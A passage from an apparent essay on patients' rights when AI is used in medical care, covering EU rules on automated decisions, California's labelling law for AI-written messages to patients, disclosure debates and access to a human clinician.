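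Under the EU's data protection law, patients can generally refuse a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, though there are exceptions, including explicit consent. It is debatable whether a single test result counts as such a decision. European regulators have said that a token human review does not exempt a decision from the rule, because the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues describe a proposed EU charter that would give patients the right to refuse automated medical decisions and the right to meaningful human contact.

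Since 2025, California clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about their health have had to label the messages and explain how to reach a human. The law sets no deadline for that person to reply. It also exempts messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed, which gives a busy clinic a reason to approve messages quickly rather than label them.

Ethicists disagree about whether clinicians should always have to disclose their use of AI. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues note the argument that compulsory disclosure may do more harm than good. A warning on every AI-drafted sentence could frighten patients or teach them to ignore warnings. The case for disclosure is much stronger when no clinician will check the result, because patients may otherwise assume someone has. These patients need to know what the system does not look for, such as glaucoma in a diabetic eye test,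 and whom to contact if their symptoms continue.

Patients should also be able to ask for a clinician where one can reasonably be provided, as Doctronic's users can at any point. A service that promises this has to employ enough clinicians to do it. If it handled 10,000 cases a month and 10% of patients asked, it would need 1,000 consultations a month. A village clinic without an ophthalmologist can't promise to provide one on the spot, but it can offer a remote reader or a referral and tell patients how long each would take. Emergencies need different rules, because a person in cardiac arrest can't ask for a doctor's assessment instead of a defibrillator's.

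The terms on which patients choose between an AI and a doctor matter as much as their right to choose. A patient who can have an AI renew a prescription today for $4, or see a doctor in three months for far more, may choose the AI even though they would prefer the doctor. It would be accurate to record that choice as consent, but the record would not show that the patient was content to have no clinician.
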